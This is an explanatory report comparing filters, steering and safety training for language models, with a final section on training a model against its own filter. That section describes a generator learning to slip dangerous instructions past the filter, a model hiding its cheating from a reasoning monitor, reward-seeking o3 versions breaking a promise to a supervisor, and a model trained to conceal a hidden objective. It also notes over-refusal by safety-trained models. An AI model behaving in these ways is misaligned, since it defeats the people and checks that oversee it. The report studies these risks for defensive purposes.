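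Fallback is the best-supported option for long tasks. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench attempts switched to Opus partway through. Fable still scored only slightly below Mythos on nearly all the coding tests. LatchBio also recommends turning fallback on to avoid losing an agent's progress.

But fallback works only where the developer has set it up. Code that handles errors often resends the request by a different route, and if that route has no fallback, the protection is missing where it is most needed. Users may also not know that the model has switched. According to a forum thread, *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a reply labeled Fable 5 in the code editor *Cursor* may come partly from Opus. The editor showed no sign of the change, so users had to check their usage records.

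## What direct comparisons of the three approaches found

Researchers compared filtering, steering and training most directly between 2020 and 2022. They mostly used models that had not been trained to refuse requests, and they usually measured rude or hateful text rather than dangerous instructions. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use newer models and broader measures, but most compare only two of the three approaches.

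### Further training against steering

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how often language models continue harmless openings with toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, split each in half, and had five models each continue every first half 25 times, for up to 20 tokens. Perspective API, a commercial classifier for online comments, scored every opening and continuation, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

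GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 50% of the roughly 77,000 non-toxic openings. The other models ranged from 44%, for one set to write like Wikipedia, to 60%, for GPT-1. Any single continuation was much less likely to be toxic. GPT-2's 48%, for example, implies a 2.6% chance per continuation if every opening was equally risky, and a somewhat higher average if some were riskier than others.

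Gehman and colleagues then tried several remedies on GPT-2. The table shows the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation.

| Remedy | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 88% |
| Banning a list of slurs and swearwords | 43% | 81% |
| Raising the probability of non-toxic words | 39% | 80% |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 23% | 59% |
| Steering with a classifier (PPLM) | 17% | 49% |

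PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the generator's activations as it writes. The experiment doesn't show whether PPLM or further training worked better, because PPLM was tested on fewer samples. It took 14 seconds per text, 70 times as long as plain GPT-2's 0.2 seconds, so the researchers drew only 10 continuations per opening instead of 25. With 10 draws, the figure for further training would have been between 10% and 23%, depending on how evenly the risk was spread across openings. PPLM's 17% is lower than the reported figure for further training but falls inside that range.

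Neither method was reliable. For 327 openings, every model and every remedy produced at least one text that scored 0.9 or higher.

### A filter against training in a chatbot

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, tested both a separate filter and safety training on BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. The filter read both the user's message and the bot's reply. If it flagged either one, the bot changed the subject to a random harmless topic. For the trained version, the researchers ran the same classifier over the bot's training conversations and replaced the reply with a change of subject wherever it found a problem, so the finished bot needed no filter.

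People judged the replies to 180 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. Other people compared each version of the chatbot with the original and chose which they would rather talk to.

| Version | Replies judged safe | Chosen over the original bot | Subject changed in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bot | 55.0% | | |
| Standard classifier, as a filter | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
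| Standard classifier, used for training | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Classifier with extra machine-labeled data, as a filter | 83.9% | 51% | 0.3% |
| Classifier with extra machine-labeled data, used for training | 78.3% | 49% | 0.5% |
| Classifier trained on attacks against chatbots, as a filter | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |

The filter's lead over training was 11.6 percentage points with the standard classifier, or nearly three standard errors if the two sets of ratings were independent. With the second classifier, the lead was 5.6 points, which could be due to chance. The last filter was trained on about 5,000 conversations of the same kind as the test, so its 94.4% may not hold for other conversations.

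None of these versions was significantly less engaging than the original. But when the researchers trained the bot to give a bland apology instead of changing the subject, people chose it only 40% of the time. Users cared what the bot said in place of an unsafe reply, as Zheng and colleagues later found with refusals.

Training made the bot evasive in a rougher test than the ordinary chats in the table, where it appeared to cause no false alarms. When the trained bot replied to messages from Reddit, an automatic classifier flagged 0.9% of its replies, down from 10.0% for the original, but the bot achieved this by changing the subject in 66.1% of its replies. A version trained with less weight on safety changed the subject in 12.6% of its replies, and the classifier flagged 5.6%. A block rate would not count these evasions, which replaced many replies that the filter might have blocked.

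Xu and colleagues also tried the crudest form of steering, a list of banned words. The share of replies that were flagged fell only from 10.0% to between 7.9% and 9.1%, because the bot still wrote offensive replies using permitted words. The researchers still saw a long-term case for training, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove a separate filter, and running two models takes more computing power than running one.

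### All three on the same model

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested all three approaches and their combinations on a 1.4-billion-parameter DeepMind model. For training, they removed toxic documents from the web text and trained new models from scratch on the rest, which in the strictest version was 22% of the documents. For steering, they used PPLM.

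The study's output filter was a separate classifier that scored up to four continuations and delivered the first with a toxicity score under 0.01. If none passed, it delivered the lowest-scoring one. This form of resampling always delivers a continuation, so the study did not measure how often a filter would interrupt users.

The table again shows the share of openings from RealToxicityPrompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25.

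| Method | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| Steering | 25% | 76% |
| Filtered training data | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| Steering and filtered training data | 9% | 37% |
| Steering and output filter | 3% | 23% |
| Filtered training data and output filter | 1% | 8% |
| All three | 1% | 8% |

When each approach was used alone, the output filter did best. If anything, the test favored the training approach, because Perspective API both selected the training documents and scored the results, while the output filter used a different classifier.

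Combining filtering and training also worked better than using either alone. For non-toxic openings, cleaner training data cut the toxicity rate from 44% to about 17%, and the output filter cut it to about 5%. If the two worked independently, together they would cut it to about 2%, and the measured rate was 1%. Adding steering to that combination made almost no difference, as the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations, averaged over non-toxic openings, fell only from 0.20 to 0.18.

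Welbl and colleagues then asked people to rate 300 continuations from each version they compared. The ratings confirmed that all three approaches reduced toxicity. But among texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, people rated far fewer as toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the researchers applied stronger measures. With the strongest measures, people judged most of these high-scoring texts non-toxic.

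The flag-rate formula predicts this result, because a cleaner generator leaves fewer bad texts for a classifier to flag correctly. The errors often involved the word "gay", which appeared in 30.2% of the texts from the strictest training version that scored above 0.5. Lowering the score further would have meant removing more harmless text about gay people.

### What cleaner training data cost

The strictest training version was a weaker language model. It predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Raters saw little difference in short samples, where their ratings for grammar, clarity and consistency with the opening all stayed within four percentage points of the original model's.

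The original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered versions were worse at predicting text about the women. Their predictions also worsened more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested several methods on tweets and found that they made even harmless tweets harder for the models to predict. Part of that loss probably arose because the methods used online comments as training data, and these differ from tweets.

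An output filter could do similar damage without showing it on this measure. Welbl and colleagues measured the damage with loss per token, which rises when a model gives real text a lower probability. If a filter lets through at least a share ε of the texts on some subject, each n tokens long, the loss per token on that subject rises by at most

−ln(ε) / n.

A filter that accepted only 1% of 100-token passages about women would raise the loss by no more than 0.046. The strictest version of training raised the loss by 0.17 even on the least toxic web text. A low loss can't show that a filter treats subjects fairly, so a company has to count false alarms for each subject separately.

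### Filtering and training together in 2022

Two large chatbots combined training with choosing among several candidate replies. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described Google's chatbot of that name, which had up to 137 billion parameters. The chatbot wrote several candidates, scored each for safety and quality, dropped those below a safety threshold and delivered the best remaining one. The researchers used the same scores to select 800,000 of 2.5 million conversation turns for training the generator.

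On a test of provocative conversations, filtering and training together raised the share of safe replies from 88.0% to 94.6%, so unsafe replies fell by more than half. The share of sensible replies also rose, from 80.2% to 92.8%. The final LaMDA, which could also look up facts, reached 95.2% on safety. Because the researchers introduced filtering and training together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

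The LaMDA results show that increasing model size improved safety less than the two measures did. Without either measure, going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised safety only from 84.8% to 88.0%, while the small model with both measures reached 93.8%. The filter also added little computation because LaMDA scored its own replies. It had already processed the conversation and the candidate reply, so a score took only a few more tokens.

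Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, separated the two effects better. Their chatbot, Sparrow, came from a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and had 23 rules, such as not making threats and not giving financial advice. It wrote eight candidates, four of them with the help of web searches. One model predicted which reply people would prefer, and another predicted whether each reply broke a rule. The ranking score was

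preference · (r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ)^(1/n),

where preference runs from 0 to 1 and rᵢ is the predicted chance that the reply follows rule i. The researchers also used both models as rewards in reinforcement learning.

People preferred the answers more often when the system chose among several candidates, whether the generator had only a prompt, had learned from good examples or had gone through reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training reduced rule-breaking when people tried to provoke it. Reinforcement learning combined with choosing among eight candidates did best on both measures, and people got that system to break the targeted rule in 8% of conversations. Glaese and colleagues call the two methods complementary.

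The formula may explain why ranking helped more with preference than it might have with rules. Suppose a reply is certain to follow 22 of the 23 rules and has a 90% chance of breaking the remaining one. Its rule score is 0.1^(1/23), or about 0.90, so the likely violation lowers its score by only about 10%. A filter with a threshold for each rule would have rejected the reply.

Reinforcement learning for preference alone increased rule-breaking, and the researchers needed the rule scores and examples of attacks to reduce it. The trained model was also less willing to say "I don't know". On a test of social bias, its accuracy on questions with no clear answer fell from 87% to 65%, and its mistakes tended to follow stereotypes. Its general knowledge did not measurably change.

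### What has changed since

These results may understate how well training can work. Welbl and colleagues only cleaned the training data, and Xu and colleagues trained their bot to change the subject. Developers now train models by directly rewarding safe and helpful answers, as the Qwen team and Yuan and colleagues did.

Steering has become faster. *BarrierSteer* (2026) adjusts activations with a single formula instead of a search at every token. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, so even steering every token of a 300-token answer would add about 0.7 seconds. It was more than 50 times as fast as the two methods it was timed against. The study also tests more of what matters to a product than older studies did, covering attacks, over-refusal, general knowledge and mathematics on four model families.

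None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described below compares all three approaches on one current model while measuring harm, over-refusal, usefulness and computation, but their two-way comparisons answer parts of the question.

### Adding a filter to a finished model

Anthropic tested its first classifiers on requests written to defeat Claude's training, a choice that favors the classifiers. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) used standard test sets instead. Without a filter, its generator answered 349 of 520 openly harmful requests from AdvBench and 178 of the 200 unsafe questions in XSTest. When a filter called Jev screened the requests, those numbers fell to 2 and 15.

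That filter was an input classifier. Another version of the system also checked the answers to requests with mid-range scores, but on these sets the input filter had left little for an output check to catch.

A program that searched for refusal phrases counted only three refusals among the generator's answers to XSTest's harmless questions, and one of those was actually a normal answer about pineapples joining political parties. Many over-refusal figures come from this kind of keyword matching, so small differences between methods mean little.

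*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) tested an output filter on eight models. Without web access, the filter reduced harmful answers from 24.6% to 3.6%, with a false positive rate of 7% to 9%. When the models worked as agents that searched the web, the filter reduced harmful answers from 46.4% to 5.1%, but the false positive rate about tripled, to between 21% and 25%. Every request in the test was harmful, so the false positives were all safe answers to harmful requests, and the rate for ordinary users could be much lower.

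### Training a model that already has a filter

In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) tested whether training still helps when a filter is in place. They put the same filter, Llama Guard 2, on four generators before and after reinforcement learning. The reward combined answer quality with how clearly the filter could classify the answer. GPT-4.1 then scored what the user would receive, counting a blocked answer as completely harmless and as unhelpful as possible.

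| Generator | Harm score, filter only | Harm score, filter and training | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

Harm fell for all four models, though the evidence for the largest was weak. Helpfulness rose significantly for the smallest Qwen model and for Gemma, but the changes for the other two could be due to chance. This agrees with the earlier finding that the benefits of training and filtering add up. The results may not carry over to ordinary use, because just over half the prompts were attempts to get around safety training, and the generators were trained on answers of at most 96 tokens.

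Training can also add refusals that aren't included in a filter's flag rate. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a finding by Campbell and colleagues that models trained for safety refuse too much, particularly on defensive security work such as analyzing malware. Fable 5's users had the same problem with its filters, so replacing a filter with training would not necessarily solve it.

### Steering against training, and against other steering

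*UniDetox* (2025) compares training with steering on OPT, Falcon and Llama 2, three open models of about seven billion parameters each. It trains each model on text that an older model, GPT-2 XL, generated to reduce toxicity. This training reduced toxicity more than any other method on all three models, with the same settings for each. DExperts, a steering method, uses a pair of smaller models to push the generator away from toxic words. Its results varied more from model to model.

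Ordinary text from GPT-2 XL also made the other models less toxic, so the specially designed text may explain only part of the reduction. All three models are several years old, and the study measured toxicity, whereas most current filters target dangerous requests.

In comparisons among steering methods, intervening less mostly worked better. Einbinder and colleagues tested their method against three others that change answers more often. On answers that were already safe, those three reduced helpfulness, similarity to the original, and even safety. In CARE's tests, steering only the flagged passages also worked better.

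For most products, the evidence favors training the generator first and keeping a filter behind it. Steering has the least support as a replacement for either, but it can produce acceptable answers in some cases where the filter would still block the trained model's output. The table combines the direct comparisons with results on individual methods.

| | Separate filter | Steering | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
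| Harmful output | Largest reductions: toxic results from 44% to 5% (Welbl and colleagues), unsafe replies from 45% to 13% (Xu and colleagues) | Smaller reduction in the same test: 44% to 25% (Welbl and colleagues) | In between: 44% to 17% (Welbl and colleagues), 45% to 24% (Xu and colleagues); newer methods may do better |
| False alarms | Adds its own, and more on unfamiliar text | Few visible blocks, but false flags can still change good answers | Fewer bad replies to flag, but can cause needless refusals and evasions |
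| Answer quality | Unchanged unless the filter blocks the answer | Often falls if steering is constant, less if it is selective | Can rise or fall, depending on the data and reward |
| Delay | Little with streaming; longer if the product resamples | From milliseconds per token to 70 times the normal writing time | None |
| Cost | Extra computation on every request, about 1% in Anthropic's latest system | Extra computation on steered answers, and usually access to the generator's internals | Paid once, then again whenever the rules change |
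| Strength of evidence | Strong: human ratings, attack tests and live traffic | Weakest: mostly small or older models, with little data from real products | Moderate: human ratings and controlled tests, but few measurements of filter flags |

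## What happens when the model is trained against its own filter

A company that wants fewer blocks can reward the generator for passing the filter. Researchers disagree about whether the generator then learns to leave out forbidden content or to write it in ways the filter misses, and the flag rate falls in either case.

### Two ways to reach a flag rate of zero

The earlier generator answers a dangerous request with full instructions 97% of the time, a refusal 2% of the time and a safe partial answer 1% of the time. In this example, its filter catches 95% of the instructions and never flags a refusal or a partial answer. Training the generator until it writes nothing that the filter flags, while leaving the relative odds of everything else unchanged, produces the restricted distribution p*. This keeps 7.85% of the original answers, made up of the 4.85% whose instructions the filter missed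 and the 3% that were refusals or partial answers. The trained generator therefore gives full instructions 62% of the time.

| | Flag rate on this request | User gets dangerous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with the filter on | 92% | 4.9% |
| After training, if the generator learned what the filter misses | 0% | 62% |
| After training, if the generator learned the rule | 0% | 0% |

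Most of the damage comes from requests like this one, where safety depended almost entirely on the filter. If every request carried the same 2% risk of a bad reply, training to p* would increase the bad replies that reach users from 1,000 to only about 1,024 per million.

In real training, penalizing the instructions that the filter catches also makes similar instructions less likely, including some that the filter would have missed. If the misses are scattered at random, the easiest thing for the generator to learn is probably to stop giving instructions, but if they share some feature, it can learn to give instructions with that feature instead. For example, the HarmBench classifier missed more unsafe answers when Eiras and colleagues had them retold as stories. A generator rewarded for passing that classifier might start telling more stories, even if nobody intended it.

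The experiments that used a guard model as the reward showed signs of both outcomes. Harm fell after training in both Ball and Haupt's experiment and the Qwen team's, as judged by other models. But a general model still judged some answers from the Qwen team's generator unsafe, and most of those got past a guard model.

### Where the true score turns down

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a developer can optimize a score before the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a reward model with six billion parameters stood in for human judgment and provided the "gold" score. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimized GPT-3 series generators against the proxies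 and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

They did this with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. As optimization continued, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized generator and the original. The gold score followed

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d),

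where α and β are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), and by twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from tests with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for n up to 60,000.

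A product that picks the best of eight drafts doesn't go far along this curve. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for eight drafts and 5.9 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Without a penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a long run can go well past the peak.

Random noise in the proxy wouldn't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score, X, plus independent noise, Z, and both followed a normal distribution, the expected gold gain would be a fixed share of the proxy gain:

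Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

(Z here is the noise, not the pass probability.) If the noise varied as much as the gold score, half of every gain in the proxy score would be real, and more optimization would still help a little. Since the gold score fell, the proxies must also have made other kinds of errors, such as overrating certain unusual answers.

Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Generator size mattered less than one might expect, as generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

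Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a generator can usefully move for a given amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, they found that the true gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

Once the distance K passes log M, where M is the number of comparisons, moving the model further adds nothing and risks over-optimization. Doubling the useful distance therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. The full formula also accounts for how well comparisons on one request carry over to others. The square-root-of-log pattern very closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

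Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

Unlike these reward models, a filter that gives a pass-or-fail reward offers nothing extra once an answer passes, so training doesn't push the generator toward ever higher scores. Reaching p* requires a KL divergence of −log Z, where Z is again the pass probability. That is 0.01 for a request with Z = 0.99, but 2.5 for the dangerous request above. The average across requests can hide this difference. If 1% of requests have Z = 0.05 and the rest have Z = 0.99, the average divergence is only 0.04, even though the generator has changed a great deal on the requests that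 matter most.

### Training against a monitor of the reasoning

Some filters read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made such a monitor's verdict part of the reward. Their model sometimes cheated on programming tasks and often revealed this in its reasoning. A little training against the monitor improved the model's behavior. With too much, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed its intention to cheat, so the monitor missed it. The researchers advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning, even if that means giving up some gains in behavior.

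This is a reason to be cautious about Qwen3Guard's guard-only reward, which requires both the generator's reasoning and its answer to look safe. The Qwen team's results don't show whether the same thing happened there.

### Learning what the grader rewards

Besides learning one filter's gaps, a generator might learn the more general strategy of working out what is checking its output and satisfying that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The work came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar risks. They define a grader to include both the program that scores answers in training and a monitor in a finished product, so an output filter would count.

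Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that follows its developer's wishes and one that follows the grader behave identically whenever the developer and grader agree. To tell them apart, the researchers trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one way of writing code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They then compared how often the two copies wrote code in a given style. A large difference in the direction of the graders' preferences indicates reward-seeking.

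*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applied the test to several stages of one OpenAI o3 reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Later stages tended to follow the grader's supposed preference more strongly, while a preference for users over developers, or the reverse, changed much less. In one variant of the test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish the task without it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finished tasks, and 9% if it had learned that they reward honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

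The gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. In the early version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The models were also unfinished, so the result doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), by a student on an AI safety course, tested for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. So reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, though a single test on a different model can't explain why o3 changed.

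### Why unrewarded traits spread

Training can make a trait more common even if the reward never mentions it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change follows an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of a trait in an output, and ω the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. For a trait that people can read off the output itself, the change in its average level is

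Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. Anything that tends to accompany rewarded outputs therefore becomes more common.

In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from another person, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the training hints were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Following hints had usually led to reward, so training reinforced that habit along with correct answers.

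Refusals can spread in the same way when a model is rewarded only for passing the filter, which probably happened to the generator trained on Qwen3Guard's verdicts alone.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simpler mathematical model, reaches the same conclusion. This is because a habit suited to one task earns a reward only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn one in any task. Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training reduced misconduct faster, which is awkward for developers because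 variety may well also encourage reward seeking.

### Evidence that good behavior carries over

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) give the best reason for optimism in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into an otherwise ordinary reinforcement-learning run at OpenAI. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model given the same amount of training without this data. The benchmarks where it improved included tests of deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Training on health conversations alone improved behavior on other subjects, and training without any health or science examples still improved answers about health.

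Many of those benchmarks used grading methods that weren't used in training. If the model had only learned its own grader's blind spots, its scores from other graders shouldn't have improved so much. A defender of the reward-seeking explanation can reply that a reward-seeking model would try to satisfy any grader it recognized. Højmark and colleagues make this point about alignment tests in general, and add that training against bad behavior may change only a model's beliefs about what earns a reward.

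Benchmarks alone can't settle this, but Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the good behavior. Prompts that told the model to play a harmful character affected it less than the comparison model. Further training on bad medical advice also did less damage outside medicine, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning at all, so the difference may not be due entirely to the beneficial traits. The training rewarded traits in realistic conversations rather than passing a product's filter, which is a narrower target and probably easier to satisfy in the wrong way.

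### Keeping a check outside the training

The most direct precaution is to train the generator on one classifier and check its output with another. Suppose the second filter in the dangerous-request example also misses 5% of instructions. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the training filter, the share of attempts that give the user instructions falls from 62% to about 3%. If it misses 60% of what the training filter misses, the share falls only to 37%. A company therefore needs filters with different weaknesses. These may become harder to find if more capable models make more similar mistakes, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports.

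The experiment by Gao and colleagues shows how valuable a held-out score is for detecting over-optimization, because the gold score revealed that the generator was getting worse and the proxy score did not. But the gold model was correct by definition, whereas a real held-out classifier can make mistakes. A real classifier also becomes part of the training, and so is no longer held out, if the developer retrains the generator whenever the classifier flags its outputs. Even choosing the model version with the best held-out score is a mild form of best-of-n.

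People can look for problems that no classifier was built to find. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which four human teams investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. According to the original paper, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data and could only query it, as is often the case for outside auditors of commercial products.

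The evidence for penalizing a generator's distance from the original model is weaker than the method's popularity suggests. In Gao and colleagues' tests, this KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It could keep the generator from going past the peak score, but it didn't raise the peak, and a developer still needs an independent measure to find it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers more cautiously, reduced over-optimization.

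### Measuring a generator that has learned from its filter

If a company knows its filter's error rates, it can rearrange the flag-rate formula to estimate the share of bad replies:

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Training on the filter invalidates this estimate because it changes the true positive rate. In the dangerous-request example, that rate falls from 95% to zero. A company still using the old value would estimate that the generator never gives dangerous instructions, when it gives them 62% of the time. The lower flag rate means that fewer users have responses blocked, but the company needs other evidence to tell whether users are safer.

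After training, a developer would have to measure the filter's error rates again on the new generator's answers, using labels from people or from a classifier that the training never used. If reviewers read 3,000 random replies and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all replies are bad. They would learn more by giving the new generator the requests that tripped the filter before training and reading its answers. If it gives dangerous instructions 62% of the time on one of these requests, the chance of seeing none in ten answers is less than one in 10,000.
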